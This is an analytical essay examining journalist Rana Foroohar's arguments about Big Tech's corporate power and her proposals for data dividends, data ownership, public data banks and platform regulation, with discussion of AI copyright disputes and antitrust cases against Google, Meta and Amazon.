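# Rana Foroohar on regulating AI and data

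## Foroohar's central claim: the problem is corporate power

Rana Foroohar (born 1970) is an American journalist who writes about business and the global economy. She joined the Financial Times as a columnist and associate editor in March 2017, after thirteen years at Newsweek and six at Time, and is also CNN's global economic analyst. Her first book, *Makers and Takers* (2016), argued that American finance had stopped supporting the rest of business. Her second, *Don't Be Evil* (2019), extended this criticism to the large technology companies and takes its title from Google's old motto. She has since written about deglobalisation and, according to her biography in Hidden Forces' *How Melting Ice Is Redrawing the Global Order* (2026), about the Arctic. Her fullest statements on technology companies date from 2018 and 2019 and reflect her views at that time.

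She also has a formal tie to the movement whose ideas she writes about, which makes her a participant in the argument over monopoly as well as a reporter of it. The Open Markets Institute, an American organisation that campaigns against monopoly, listed her on its board of directors in December 2026. The University of Sheffield's *Rana Foroohar* puts her on the institute's advisory board instead, while Penguin Random House's *Rana Foroohar*, from her publisher, says only "the board". The directorship is better supported, because the institute lists the two boards separately and had already described her as a board member in *Who wins in the battle between nation states and Big Tech?* (2023). She may have moved from one board to the other.

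Foroohar argues that many separate complaints about technology (lost privacy, addictive apps, failing newspapers, weak wages) stem from the power of a few platforms. A platform is a company that runs a digital service through which other people and firms communicate, search, advertise or trade. Several of the largest practise surveillance capitalism, a business model of collecting data on people's behaviour and earning money by predicting or steering what they do. Foroohar described this as "the industrial-scale monetisation of personal data" in a 2019 column that appears alongside an extract from her book in WBUR's *'Don't Be Evil'* (2019). She argues that much of the resulting income is economic rent, money a firm earns from controlling something scarce, beyond what its own contribution would earn under competition.

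### The 80 percent figure

Foroohar usually opens her case with a statistic from the McKinsey Global Institute, the consulting firm's research arm. By her account, its survey found that about 80 percent of corporate wealth sat in roughly 10 percent of firms, those richest in data and intellectual property. She explained in the Carnegie Council's *The Dangers of a Digital Democracy, with Rana Foroohar* (2018) that she came across the survey after she started at the Financial Times and decided to follow the money. She repeated the figure to the interviewer Andy Fitch in 2019. In *Evil is Baked into Big Tech's Business Plan. Now What?*, her conversation with Lynn Parramore, she described it as 80 percent of corporate "value".

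McKinsey measured something narrower. For the McKinsey Global Institute's *'Superstars'*, researchers took nearly 6,000 firms with annual revenues above $1 billion and ranked them by economic profit, which is

economic profit = invested capital × (return on capital − cost of capital).

A firm with $10 billion invested, a 12 percent return and an 8 percent cost of capital makes an economic profit of $400 million. A firm that earns exactly 8 percent makes none, however big it is. The top tenth of firms captured 80 percent of economic profit. The researchers found that the middle 80 percent of firms made almost none in total, and that the bottom tenth destroyed as much value as the top tenth created. The top tenth's 80 percent share must therefore be a share of the gains before losses are subtracted.

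That figure measures profit over a period, which is different from a firm's wealth or market value. McKinsey's 575 superstar firms are also not mostly technology companies; they include banks, manufacturers and old consumer brands. Nearly half of them dropped out of the top tenth in each of the past two business cycles, and the researchers found no economy-wide decline in that turnover after adjusting for the growth of mergers. Foroohar may have had an earlier publication in mind, since the number was circulating before she joined the paper. But Wladawsky-Berger (2016), summarising a special report in The Economist, also gave it as a share of profits.

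Her point is still partly right after the correction. Concentration did rise: *The Corporate World Has Its Own Inequality Problem*, published by BloombergQuint, puts the top tenth's share a decade earlier at 75 percent. The firms McKinsey calls superstars own more intangible assets than their peers, and in the leading sectors the extra returns go more to companies than to workers. This evidence is consistent with profits at the top of global business being very unequal and skewed towards firms with software, patents and brands, but it does not show that a handful of data companies hold most of the corporate world's wealth.

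### Lock-in and the hidden price

Foroohar says such firms would keep their position through the network effect. A service becomes more useful to each user as others join, so it becomes harder to leave as it grows. She told Fitch that if Google went down, you would probably take a walk, drink some coffee and check back later "rather than use Bing", although Google often says that competition is a click away.

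This is a weak example of lock-in. People who leave Facebook lose touch with the friends who stay, however good the rival service is, but switching from Google to Bing has no such effect. If she waits for Google anyway, the reason may be habit, or it may be that Google's results are better, as Google's defenders would say. In search, size helps mainly through data. As people gravitate to the popular service, the company learns more about what they want, and it can use that knowledge, and the money it brings, to stay ahead or buy up competitors. A 2019 review in UnHerd describes the book's account of this loop, which draws on the work of Google's chief economist, Hal Varian.

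Foroohar thinks the companies foresaw all this. She emphasizes the 1998 paper in which Google's founders, then students at Stanford, described their search engine. In an appendix, they predicted that search engines funded by advertising would be biased towards advertisers and against users. The passage is good evidence that they understood the conflict of interest in the business they later built. Foroohar also told Parramore that monopoly power "was always the aim", but the passage doesn't show that they planned a monopoly.

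Users pay no money for search or social media, but they hand over data without any way of knowing what it is worth. In the Carnegie Council interview, Foroohar invoked Adam Smith to argue that a market needs equal access to information, transparency about what the parties are buying and selling, and a shared moral framework. She said dealings between Facebook and its users have none of these. She cited no passage from Smith, and the list is best read as her own gloss. The first two items belong more to the modern economics of information, and the third is closer to Smith's *The Theory of Moral Sentiments* than to *The Wealth of Nations*.

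The argument does not depend on Smith. A visible price lets a buyer compare what she gives with what she gets, and compare one seller with another. The user of a free service cannot see how much data the company takes or how much it earns from that data, so she cannot shop around for a service that takes less. Asking for less data would therefore win a rival few customers.

Hidden prices alone, though, are a case for disclosure. Sellers of used cars and insurance also know more than their customers, and nobody proposes to break them up for that reason. Hidden prices become a problem of corporate power only when users are also locked in, because a user who learned the exact value of her data would be hardly better off if she still had nowhere else to go.

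### Why competition law misses it

US competition law mostly applies the consumer welfare standard, which judges a company's conduct by its effect on consumers, in practice largely on prices. Foroohar traces the standard to the judge Robert Bork, whose approach prevailed under the Reagan administration in the 1980s. As she summarised it in 2018, companies could grow as big as they liked so long as consumer prices fell. A free service passes that test almost automatically. Her summary simplifies the standard, which in principle also covers quality and innovation, but harm to either is much harder to prove in court than a price rise.

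She draws here on the legal scholar Lina Khan, who argued that a company should not own a network and also compete in the commerce that runs over it. Foroohar told Fitch that prices also fell in the age of the railway monopolies, and that the government broke them up anyway because an economy cannot work with a few companies owning everything. She wants regulators to consider what a company does for workers, suppliers and towns as well as for shoppers. In 2018 she gave the example of Walmart, which lowered prices but also closed Main Street shops and squeezed its supply chain.

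Foroohar knows that critics call such a test too vague to apply. She answers that the Federal Reserve already works under a broad mandate, because the Community Reinvestment Act of 1977 tasked it with promoting community development. This is weak support for her test, because examiners under that act look at the fairly specific question of whether banks lend in the communities where they do business. A judge weighing cheaper groceries against closed shops would have no common unit for comparing them. Existing law can also work against the platforms. Hoffman (2026), in *The Robber Barons Are Back. Here's What We Should Do About It*, points to a successful antitrust case against Google.

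### The comparison with banks before 2008

Foroohar, who had written a book on finance, saw technology companies as the financial industry's successors. She told Fitch that both industries are like an hourglass, in which money and information have to pass through a narrow middle controlled by a few firms that charge what they like. Technology companies charge in data, and only they can see everything that flows through.

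The likeness holds for size, opacity and lobbying. Both industries sell things that outsiders struggle to understand, and both have spent heavily on persuading the people who write their rules. Steven Poole (2019), in *Who will take on the behemoths of Big Tech?*, calls the book "excellent". He credits Foroohar with showing "forensically" how the companies achieved regulatory capture (shaping their rules or regulator to suit themselves) and also "cognitive capture" of the public debate, partly by funding the academics who study them.

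The banks of 2008 were dangerous because of how they failed. They had borrowed money that lenders could withdraw at short notice, put it into assets they could not sell quickly, and held little capital to absorb losses. When lenders panicked, the banks had to sell assets, which pushed prices down and spread losses to other banks. Nothing similar happens when people leave a social network, because they have no deposits to withdraw and their leaving does not bankrupt other networks.

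By the book's own figures, Apple held $285 billion in cash against about $122 billion of debt, so it could have repaid all of it and kept $163 billion. Foroohar's worry in that chapter is more indirect. Much of the cash was in bonds, and Poole takes up her suggestion that a few companies with such holdings could move the markets, or crash them. She put the corporate bond market at $10.17 trillion in 2018. Even if all of Apple's cash had been in corporate bonds, it would have made up less than 3 percent of that market.

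She also wondered whether technology companies might play the "spoiler role" in the next downturn. The pandemic brought one within months, and the companies came through it stronger. In the IMF's *Rana Foroohar on the Economic and Social Force of Big Tech* (2021), Foroohar herself argues that their wealth and power had grown enormously in the meantime. Wheeler (2026), in *How an AI bust can make Big AI bigger*, expects a similar result from a crash in AI, with dominant firms absorbing weakened rivals much as happened among the railroads. That is close to the opposite of the banking problem. Foroohar's argument about dependence is stronger. She told Fitch that Amazon had become one of the country's largest logistics companies and a crucial service provider to the federal government. A customer that relies on Amazon this heavily has reason to fear an outage or a change of terms even if the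 company never comes near insolvency.

### Are they big because they are good?

The main objection to this argument is that these companies may have grown because people like what they make. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *Monopoly Myths* (2021) that leading firms have generally gained market share by being more innovative than their competitors, and that their growth does not indicate reduced economic welfare. A post on the World Bank's finance blog says that Amazon and similar firms kept prices down because they put growth ahead of profits, and that consumers benefited.

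Foroohar does not really dispute the benefit to consumers, but she points to the effects on everybody else. She told Fitch in 2019 that fewer start-ups were getting seed funding and fewer companies were managing to go public. Venture capitalists had described to her "dark zones" in data analysis, smart cars and AI where it was almost impossible for newcomers to get a foothold, and any that did could expect an offer from Google or Facebook. She said incomes had stayed flat for twenty years, and that the newest technology giants employed fewer people relative to their market value than Microsoft or IBM, which had in turn employed fewer than General Motors. Small software firms, biotech companies and chip suppliers also repeatedly told her that the biggest companies were squashing them. A modern device contains ten or twenty thousand pieces of intellectual property, and its maker wants to pay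 as little as possible for each.

These points differ a good deal in strength. The one about suppliers is the strongest because it includes a mechanism and describes a harm that a price test would miss, since squeezing suppliers can make the product cheaper. But it rests on the testimony of interested parties, and there is evidence on the other side. The McKinsey Global Institute's *The new global competition for corporate profits* describes Amazon and Alibaba as launching pads for thousands of small and medium-sized firms. Both accounts could be true, since a seller can get her customers through Amazon and still resent its terms.

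The argument from wages is much weaker. Pay can stagnate while platforms grow without the platforms being the cause. The World Bank post agrees that workers in routine jobs may not have gained, but attributes this to technology that would have reduced the value of their work whichever firm introduced it. The argument from the decline in start-ups falls somewhere between the two. Buying up rivals is a plausible cause of the decline, but Foroohar's evidence is timing and interviews, and neither separates the effect of these purchases from other causes.

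Foroohar can fairly say that ITIF addresses how the companies got to the top, while she is mostly concerned with how they stay there. A company can win its market with a better product and then keep that market by buying whoever makes the next better one.

UnHerd's reviewer calls the book "highly readable and thoroughly researched" but complains that Foroohar ascribes "supernatural powers" to technology, as when she compares the smartphone to magic. The reviewer also says she blames technology for the 2016 votes for Brexit and Donald Trump when she should have looked at politics, and points out that Barack Obama's campaign had already used the same targeting methods. The reviewer seems right about elections, and the criticism is a useful warning about the book's more exaggerated passages. The reviewer's other main complaint is that Big Tech differs less from railways and oil companies than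 Foroohar believes. This does little to weaken her argument, and it even supports her proposal to separate networks from the commerce that runs over them. She models that proposal partly on the treatment of the nineteenth-century railways, and an old remedy should fit Big Tech better the more it resembles older monopolies.

### Does the power still come from data?

AI has challenged Foroohar's premise about data more than her other premises. In 2018 she told the Carnegie Council that AI was built on data and quantum computing. She was wrong about quantum computing, since today's systems run on conventional chips, and her claim about data is now disputed. Goldstein and Salib (2026), writing in the Minnesota Law Review, argue that AI companies now compete to build virtual environments in which their models learn by doing, rather than to accumulate training data. They add that a little market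 power might even be good for an industry that innovates quickly with only a few companies. *The Great AI Monopoly That Wasn't*, from the International Center for Law & Economics, argues more bluntly that nobody has demonstrated lasting market power or harm to competition, despite several years of the AI boom and investigations by regulators.

Writers closer to Foroohar have meanwhile restated the case with less emphasis on data. Brookings' *From open internet to open intelligence* (2026) argues that the technology giants are using their existing market power to shut others out of AI. Colville (2026), in *The Next Big Tech Monopoly Could Be Your Personal AI Agent*, warns that one or a few companies could come to control the AI agents through which people deal with everyone else. These agents are programs that carry out tasks on a person's behalf. Colville works for the European arm of the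 Open Markets Institute, so the paper reflects current thinking in Foroohar's own camp. In both versions, a company gains power by standing between users and the market, as in Foroohar's hourglass, and it could do so without having the most training data. Personal data would still matter, since an agent that compares health insurance plans or registers its user with a new doctor needs intimate details about that person.

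## Who should own personal data and be paid for it

Late in 2019, Foroohar told Parramore that she wanted public data banks, a digital bill of rights, and payments to citizens from what companies earn on their data. The year before, she had also been interested in letting people own and sell their data. She treated these as parts of one programme, but they would give control and money to different people.

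| Idea | Who holds the right | Who decides on use | Who gets the money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual ownership | Each person | Each person, by contract | The seller |
| Data dividend or wealth fund | The public as a whole | The companies, as now | Citizens, by cheque or through public services |
| Public data bank | A public body | Elected governments | Foroohar did not say |
| Digital bill of rights | Each person, who cannot sell it | Each person, within limits set by law | Nobody |

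### What a dividend would pay

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, proposed a "digital dividend" in February 2019, arguing that consumers should share in the wealth created from their data, as Fortune (2019) reported. Foroohar took up the idea that year. She told Fitch that a government could find a way to value the data, tax the companies, put the revenue in a fund and pay it out to individuals, much as Alaska does with its oil money. She also suggested to Publishers Weekly that a fund could pay for education and infrastructure.

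In the same interview she said the money to be shared was $80 billion, from digital advertising and the sale of customer data. She gave no source, year or country for the figure. It is revenue, so the companies still have to pay for engineers and data centres out of it. It also seems to include advertising that needs little personal data, such as an advertisement for a plumber shown to someone who searches for "plumber".

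Suppose, generously, that the whole sum was annual American income from personal data. The United States had about 255 million adults, so

$80 billion ÷ 255 million ≈ $314 per adult per year.

A 10 percent levy would have raised $8 billion, or about $31 per adult a year. Even a 100 percent levy would have paid each adult only $26 a month. The industry has grown since then, and PPC Land (2026) puts US digital advertising revenue at $294.6 billion for 2025. A 10 percent levy on that amount would pay about $116 per adult a year, assuming the same number of adults.

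Alaska's payment is $1,200 for 2026 and passed $3,200 in 2022, according to Schena (2026), in *16 Nobel laureates just warned AI could displace workers*. Paying $1,200 to 255 million adults would cost $306 billion, more than the American digital advertising industry took in last year. Hill (2019), in *Gov. Newsom's California data dividend idea is a dead end*, rightly called the likely sums "peanuts". Newsom told his staff to draw up a proposal, but they had released no details when CalMatters published *How much is my data worth?*.

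A dividend does even less to curb corporate power. A company that hands over a tenth of its advertising revenue keeps the rest, along with all the data, and can still make money by collecting more. The public also gets a bigger cheque when companies track people more closely.

Foroohar had already raised a similar concern about universal basic income, a regular payment to everybody. In her 2018 Carnegie Council interview, she said that a cheque could not replace the meaning people find in work. She also suspected that its supporters in Silicon Valley saw it as an easy way to make sure "the pitchforks don't come for them". A data dividend invites the same suspicion, especially at only $31 a person. Her second version of the fund is better because the money would do more good undivided. Eight billion dollars a year is a substantial budget for schools or public infrastructure.

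The comparison with oil also has problems. The economist Ioana Marinescu explained in Forbes' *California Wants To Copy Alaska And Pay People A 'Data Dividend'* that Alaskans get equal shares because the oil belongs equally to all of them. With data, people will ask whether theirs is worth more than their neighbour's. Some people's data is often worth more to advertisers, and paying by value would send the largest cheques to people with the most to spend. The Progressive Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, objects that data is not scarce, that many people can use it at once, and that nobody can monopolise it. Only the second claim is clearly right. A thousand companies could use the same purchase history, whereas a barrel of oil can be burned only once. But a company can still refuse to let anyone else see its copy.

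### Selling one's own data

Individual ownership would at least leave the decision to the person concerned. In 2018 Foroohar imagined a digital identity held on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. Her identity would contain her book, her columns and "all the thoughts I've ever had", and she could license parts of it directly to buyers. She said this was possible in theory but "not yet in practice".

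Her example was selling a publisher the rights to her book, which she could already do because copyright gives an author something definite to sell. Most personal data is facts, such as where someone was on Tuesday or what they bought, and copyright does not cover facts. A blockchain could record that a person had licensed such a fact for one purpose, but the buyer would still know it afterwards.

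Much of this data also concerns more than one person. Two people write a conversation together, for example. If either may sell it, the one more willing to sell also gives up the other's privacy, and if both must agree, neither owns it in the ordinary sense. Genes are a harder case. A reader commenting on Schneier on Security's *The Problem with Treating Data as a Commodity* (2021) pointed out that selling your genetic information also sells information about your siblings. They may never learn of the sale, and they cannot change their genes if they do.

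The policy analyst Will Rinehart (2019) raised this interconnectedness at a U.S. Senate hearing on data ownership. He also drew on the economics of property to argue that control of an asset should go to whoever's investment adds more to its value. Platforms spend heavily on analysing what users do, while users invest almost nothing in their own data, so he concluded that giving users the property right would probably be inefficient. But this argument counts only the value that investment creates. If the analysis is itself the intrusion people object to, the platform's investment in it is a poor reason to give the platform control.

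Bargaining power is a more serious difficulty. A single person's data adds almost nothing to a system that learns from millions of people. The economist Maximilian Kasy (2025), in *The means of prediction and the production function of AI*, shows why with a formula that researchers at Google DeepMind fitted to language models:

L = A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28 + L₀

Here L is the model's prediction error, N is the model's size, D is the amount of training data, and L₀ is the error that remains however large N and D become. A and B are constants. Suppose that 255 million people each supplied an equal share of D. The middle term would grow by about 21 percent if half of them withdrew, but by only about a billionth if one person did. A company could therefore turn down any individual seller without noticing, though it could not do without all of them. The *Data Dividends Working Paper* (2020) likewise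 says that California's data economy would not exist without the public that generates the data.

The formula applies less well to advertising aimed at one person. Knowing that a particular woman is pregnant is valuable to a company that sells prams, regardless of what it knows about other people. She might be able to sell that fact for a meaningful amount, and people short of money would be under the most pressure to sell.

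In a 2019 column, Foroohar objected that Facebook had "lured" people between 13 and 35 into "selling their privacy". A market in personal data would consist of such sales. She could reply that the participants were young and poorly informed, and the same column reports a senator's plan to make platforms tell users what their data is worth. But EPIC (2026), an American privacy group, argues in comments to the Federal Trade Commission that people cannot foresee how companies will combine and reuse their data, or judge the size and timing of the harm. Sellers who knew what a company gains from their data today would still not know what an insurer might infer from it in ten years.

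### A right and a payment together

By contrast, Foroohar wanted her bill of rights to enshrine "basic civil liberties in the digital space", and in most countries people cannot sell their basic civil liberties. Citizens may choose not to vote but may not sell their votes, partly because a market in votes would shift power to whoever could afford them. If privacy is a right of this kind, a poor person's consent to give it up for cash should not count. But Foroohar also called data a resource of value "like labor", which people do sell.

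A bill of rights and a data dividend can be reconciled, though Foroohar did not spell out how. Labour law already forbids some bargains, such as work below the minimum wage, and leaves people free to make others. A bill of rights could likewise ban certain uses of data at any price. The government would then tax what companies earn from the uses that remain legal and pay everyone the same amount. Because the payment would not depend on how much a person disclosed, nobody would have to give up privacy to get it. This makes a dividend much more compatible with a bill of rights than a market in which people sell their data individually.

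The bill of rights and the fund still conflict somewhat, because each banned use reduces the fund's revenue, and a legislature that relies on the money will be slower to ban anything. Foroohar told Publishers Weekly that the wealth "needs to be shared with the people whose data is being sold", which implies that she accepts the selling will continue. She never said which uses she would ban, although the rest of her proposal depends on that.

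The ban would have costs too. ITIF's *The Costs of an Unnecessarily Stringent Federal Data Privacy Law* (2019) estimated that an American law with many of the main provisions of the EU's GDPR or California's privacy act could cost about $122 billion a year, or $483 per adult. That is about one and a half times the entire $80 billion Foroohar wanted to share out. The two figures do not contradict each other, because the estimate covers direct and indirect costs across the economy. The estimate is also pessimistic, and ITIF argues for narrower rules. Still, it suggests that the bill of rights would matter far more to companies than a small levy would.

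### Public data banks and the Toronto project

A data bank works better for messages, genes and data that is valuable only in bulk, because nobody has to divide the data into individual shares. A public body would set terms for everyone, so no company could avoid them by finding a cheaper seller. Foroohar's early models came from medicine. In 2018 she cited the Wellcome Trust and an Icelandic genomic bank as places that hold health data under public oversight, and said that Europe was discussing something similar for other data about citizens.

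The uses she listed included better health services, digital identities that give people access to social services, and the prevention of tax evasion. The last use should have worried her more. In the same interview she was alarmed by China's use of personal data to score its citizens, and a data bank that helps the tax office catch evaders is also a tool of state surveillance, even if the cause is good. Elections alone are weak protection against such surveillance, since a majority may be happy to have a minority watched. The bill of rights is therefore at least as necessary for the data bank as it is for the companies.

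By 2019 her example was Toronto, where Sidewalk Labs, a sister company of Google, wanted to build a sensor-equipped district on the waterfront. The Berggruen Institute's *How to Treat the Data Economy Like a Utility* describes the plan for an "independent civic data trust" that would control the data. The company had proposed the trust itself. At the end of October 2019, some weeks before Foroohar recommended the model to Parramore, Sidewalk Labs and the public agency in charge of the site agreed to go ahead without the trust. Sidewalk Labs abandoned the project in May 2020, citing the economic uncertainty of the pandemic.

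The trust never governed any data, so the Toronto case offers little evidence about whether a public data bank would work. It does show how weak a data bank is when the company supplies the investment, designs the institution and can leave whenever it likes. The Berggruen Institute also describes a stronger arrangement, in which a tax on data would fund a public board that builds a public data set and uses tax breaks to encourage companies to take part. The board would have its own money, and the public would keep the data if one company left.

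### Paying for what AI learns from

AI brought copyright holders, who already had enforceable rights, into the dispute. In a November 2023 column, which appears in Today in the Markets as *We must stop AI replicating the problems of surveillance capitalism*, Foroohar complained that the White House's proposals on AI did not deal with immediate economic harms, such as the use of copyrighted material to train models. She mentioned the copyright issue in a single sentence and proposed no system of payment.

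Courts have since given authors a partial answer, which depends largely on fair use, the American rule that allows some copying without permission. *Where US Courts Stand on AI Training* (The Rio Times, 2026) reports that two California judges sided with AI companies on fair use in June 2025, although one said that copying to train AI would often be illegal. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, settled separate claims over pirated books for $1.5 billion, with final approval in July 2026. In September 2026 a federal appeals court ruled against ROSS Intelligence, which had used a competitor's case summaries to train a rival legal search tool. The court distinguished that tool from generative AI, so it is still unsettled whether fair use covers training generative AI.

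The settlement comes to about $3,000 a book, far more than a data dividend would pay. But Anthropic paid because of how it had obtained the books, and a company that buys its copies lawfully may owe nothing for training on them. The money also doesn't reach people who contributed search or location histories. Even news publishers, which have lawyers and paywalls, are still fighting to be paid. Wagman (2026), in *AI is consuming human knowledge*, cites court filings in which an OpenAI researcher told the company's president about a way around the New York Times paywall, and he replied "ah nice". She concludes that there is still no working system for paying for the knowledge machines use.

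Several critics of the technology companies think that stronger copyright, an apparent remedy for Foroohar's complaint, would backfire. Carrier and Slater (2025), in *Worried About AI Monopoly?*, argue that the limits on copyright help to prevent monopoly, and that weakening them for AI would probably strengthen Big Tech. The writer Cory Doctorow, in Jacobin's *Is There Life After AI?* (2026), also rejects the idea that maximal copyright would save anyone from ChatGPT. The reasoning is that rich companies can buy licences to everything and start-ups cannot. Macpherson and Tumadóttir (2026), in *Creating a New Internet Bargain to Preserve Fair Use*, report that technology firms with concentrated power are already locking up data through exclusive agreements.

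This is a problem for Foroohar, whose main concern is the power of the largest companies, because a payment system can be fair to authors and still leave those companies with fewer rivals. The economist Joshua Gans would avoid the licensing problem by letting everyone train freely and compensating creators whose losses pass a threshold. Brinsa (2026), in *Involuntary Credit*, objects that a novelist who has lost her income would first have to pay experts to prove why she lost it.

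*The AI Dividend*, a 2023 proposal on security expert Bruce Schneier's site, Schneier on Security, is closer to Foroohar's fund. Large companies that train on public data would pay a fee when their systems produce output, and the fund would pay all Americans. In return, the companies would get a compulsory licence to use public data, which the owners could not refuse. Hobbyists and small American businesses would pay nothing. This design deals with exclusive contracts better than private licensing does, because nobody can buy sole access to something everyone is entitled to use. Like the California dividend, though, it lets the companies decide what to build with the data.

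### A public share in the AI companies

Senator Bernie Sanders went much further in June 2026. His American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act would impose a one-time 50 percent tax on the stock of companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, payable in shares to a public fund (Fortune, 2026). UnHerd notes that he, too, cites Alaska as a model, along with Norway. In a June survey, about seven in ten Americans supported the share transfer, according to Schena.

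Foroohar's data fund would have taxed the income from data without changing who owned the companies. She did support public shareholdings in one case, telling Fitch that the government could take stakes in firms that exploit publicly funded research, as she said Israel and the Scandinavian countries do. She wanted this only for future cases and ruled out demanding a share of Apple or Google. Sanders would take a 50% stake in existing companies and give the public votes and seats on their boards, which no version of her dividend offers.

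Those votes may achieve less than he hopes. Nathan Sanders (not the senator) and Schneier (2026) argue in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good* that public ownership would tie the government's interests to company profits. A government that owned half of an AI company would have reasons to relax regulation, suppress competition and tolerate the exploitation of users, since each could raise the value of its shares. They cite Norway, where they think the government's dependence on oil companies has inhibited climate action.

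The senator's plan would give the government real power to block decisions. Its critics don't dispute this, but they doubt the government would want to use that power once it had trillions of dollars at stake. A tax on profits and Foroohar's data levy both create some of the same temptation, but a government that collects a tenth of a company's advertising revenue has much less to lose from strict regulation than one that owns half the company.

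Their own plan handles payment and control separately. They would raise money through taxes, for example on the energy that data centres use, and have public institutions build AI models that private companies would have to match or beat. Because economists worry about growth and investment, the computer scientist Nick Vincent would rather tax the private value that companies extract from shared knowledge than tax AI or computing as such. The public models resemble Foroohar's data banks more than her dividend, since the public would own something it could use and would set the terms itself. Switzerland has already built one, Apertus, trained on appropriately licensed data. Nathan Sanders and Schneier admit that it does not seriously compete with the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic, so for now it puts little pressure on either company.

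## Rules for platforms in the United States and Europe

Foroohar also wanted an independent regulator to enforce rules on what a platform may own and what it is held responsible for, because paying people for their data would leave the platforms as large as before. She set out most of this in 2018 and 2019.

### Separating the marketplace from its owner's shop

Lina Khan's work on Amazon discusses structural separation, a rule against owning a marketplace or network and also competing on it. Foroohar supported the rule with the history of the railroads, telling Fitch that the railroad barons built the lines, then acquired the cars and much of the coal and grain inside them. A railroad could charge a rival coal company 20 percent more than it charged itself, and so could take over the coal trade.

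Suppose coal sells for $10.50 a ton, and the railroad spends $6 mining it and $4 moving it. The railroad makes 50 cents. A rival that pays the surcharge spends $4.80 on transport, so it loses 30 cents a ton. Even a more efficient rival that mined coal for $5.80 would lose 10 cents.

Foroohar said Amazon uses "that exact model today". More subtly, Amazon also decides which products shoppers see first. When she searched for school supplies for her son, she thought the top results reflected Amazon's profit margins rather than her interests. She could not have confirmed this from the results page, and sellers would also have difficulty proving it. But sellers can also use Walmart or their own websites, while a mine beside a single track has no other way to ship. Knox (2026), in *Amazon's Monopoly Problem Is Growing*, counters that Amazon uses many tactics to keep shoppers from finding a better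 deal elsewhere.

Her book is less definite about the remedy. In a passage that Carrigan quotes in *Big tech is now too-big-to-fail*, she notes that regulators can step in when big financial institutions both make markets and trade in them. She wants the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, to do the same with Big Tech. This could mean supervising the conflict of interest rather than banning it.

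The railroads also show how a ban can leave a loophole. In 1906 Congress barred them from carrying most goods they had produced. Three years later the Supreme Court ruled that a railroad could still carry coal from a company whose shares it owned. A rule for Amazon would have to cover subsidiaries, and someone would have to decide whether its delivery service is part of the marketplace or a separate business.

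That decision matters to shoppers because separation would probably end Amazon's own-brand goods on its own site and, if it included the warehouses, could make delivery slower or more expensive. Amazon (2026) says it offers the lowest prices every day, and that deals, coupons and subscriptions saved customers over $230 each on average last year. Independent sellers could still offer discounts after a separation, so the $230 doesn't measure what shoppers would lose. The claim about low prices is also hard to interpret, because if Amazon deters sellers from charging less elsewhere, it can have the lowest prices on the internet while its fees push prices up everywhere.

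In a lawsuit, the FTC and 22 states accuse Amazon of secretly overcharging advertisers by more than $20 billion, according to Law360's *FTC, AGs Say Amazon Pocketed $20B With Fraudulent Auctions*. Amazon replies that the average cost per click on its main search ads, adjusted for inflation, stayed flat from 2019 to 2024.

### What American courts decided

Google's advertising business is the best test of separation so far. Google runs the software that websites use to sell advertising space, the exchange that auctions it, and a popular tool that advertisers use to buy it. In 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema found that Google had built illegal monopolies in this business, partly by tying the exchange to the websites' software. The Justice Department asked her to make Google sell both.

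Judge Brinkema refused to break up Google's digital ads business on 2 September 2026 (ABC News, *Judge orders changes to Google's digital ads business*, 2026). A year earlier, another judge had declined to make Google sell its Chrome browser, despite a 2024 ruling that its search engine was an illegal monopoly. Montoya (2026) explains in *A Deep Dive into the Antitrust Remedies that Spared Google's Ad Tech* that Brinkema thought a break-up was too complex and noted that the government had no committed buyer. She also thought AI might disrupt this kind of advertising anyway. Google estimates that its ad exchange handles 55 million requests a second, so her caution about taking it apart is understandable.

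Brinkema imposed rules of conduct for six years, but the government had wanted fifteen. Websites will be able to reach Google's advertisers without using Google's exchange, and Google must share real-time auction data with rival exchanges. Montoya objects that the judge played down evidence that Google had replaced each abandoned tactic with a new one. This is a good argument for Foroohar's rule, because separation removes a company's motive to favour its own exchange. Under conduct rules the motive remains, and a monitor has to notice each new tactic. If rival exchanges have gained little after several years, Foroohar's case will be much stronger.

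Albergotti (2026), in *Breaking up Google could have handed more power to other monopolies*, makes the opposite objection, that weakening one giant creates or reinforces a monopoly elsewhere. He has a point about lawsuits, which deal with one company at a time, but a general law against owning a network and competing on it would also bind Google's largest rivals.

Foroohar's side lost outright against Meta, Facebook's parent, in November 2025, when a judge ruled that the company had not created a monopoly by buying Instagram and WhatsApp, according to the Georgetown Law Technology Review's *It's Time for U.S. Competition Regulators to Learn*. The FTC's monopoly case against Amazon has not reached trial. Law360's *Scheduling 'Cascade' Hangs Over Amazon's FTC, Calif. Trials* describes a dispute over whether to keep its planned late March 2027 start.

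The Google cases partly contradict Foroohar's account of American law. She said judges who care only about consumer prices would overlook a free service, yet a judge found that Google had an illegal monopoly in free search. Lemley (2025), in *Competition Law Won't Break Up Big Tech*, counted three cases in which Google had been found liable and still expected little to change. The obstacle was the remedy, so a broader test of harm would not remove it.

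### Liability for what users post

Section 230, a 1996 provision, shields online services from most liability for what their users post. Foroohar told Fitch that one or two inaccurate words in her column could get the Financial Times sued for defamation. She said Facebook could become the largest forum for child pornography and help videos of murders go viral "with no liability".

Section 230 does not protect platforms from federal criminal law or intellectual property claims, and since 2018 it has had an exception for sex trafficking. Distributing child pornography is a federal crime, so a platform that does it knowingly can be prosecuted. Section 230 matters more when a victim sues for damages. Foroohar described the trafficking exception to the Carnegie Council in March 2018 as a response to Backpage.com, a site involved in child sex trafficking. She thought the exception might lead to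 much more regulation.

Foroohar's contrast between platforms and newspapers also gets the legal distinction wrong. Section 230 protection depends on who wrote the words, so it covers the Financial Times when a reader defames someone in its online comments but does not cover Facebook for statements that Facebook writes itself.

Foroohar makes a stronger point when she says that Facebook makes money from these videos. Its software chooses which posts to promote, so the company does more than store them. Congress could keep the shield for hosting and remove it for recommendations or paid promotion. She didn't propose this distinction, and it would be hard to apply because even a simple list of search results recommends some pages over others.

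Abolishing the liability shield entirely could strengthen Facebook, which can afford lawyers and moderators, while a small forum might have to close after one lawsuit. Platforms would also have good reason to delete any post that a wealthy person complained about. Liability would do little about the murder videos, because newspapers and Facebook can often legally publish footage of a real killing.

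Companies have faced serious claims despite Section 230. Echikson (2026), in *US Courts Emerge as Tech's Sheriff*, cites a "mega" settlement by Meta over child safety. The settlement suggests that platforms do bear some legal risk, although it does not decide what Section 230 covers.

### An "FDA for technology"

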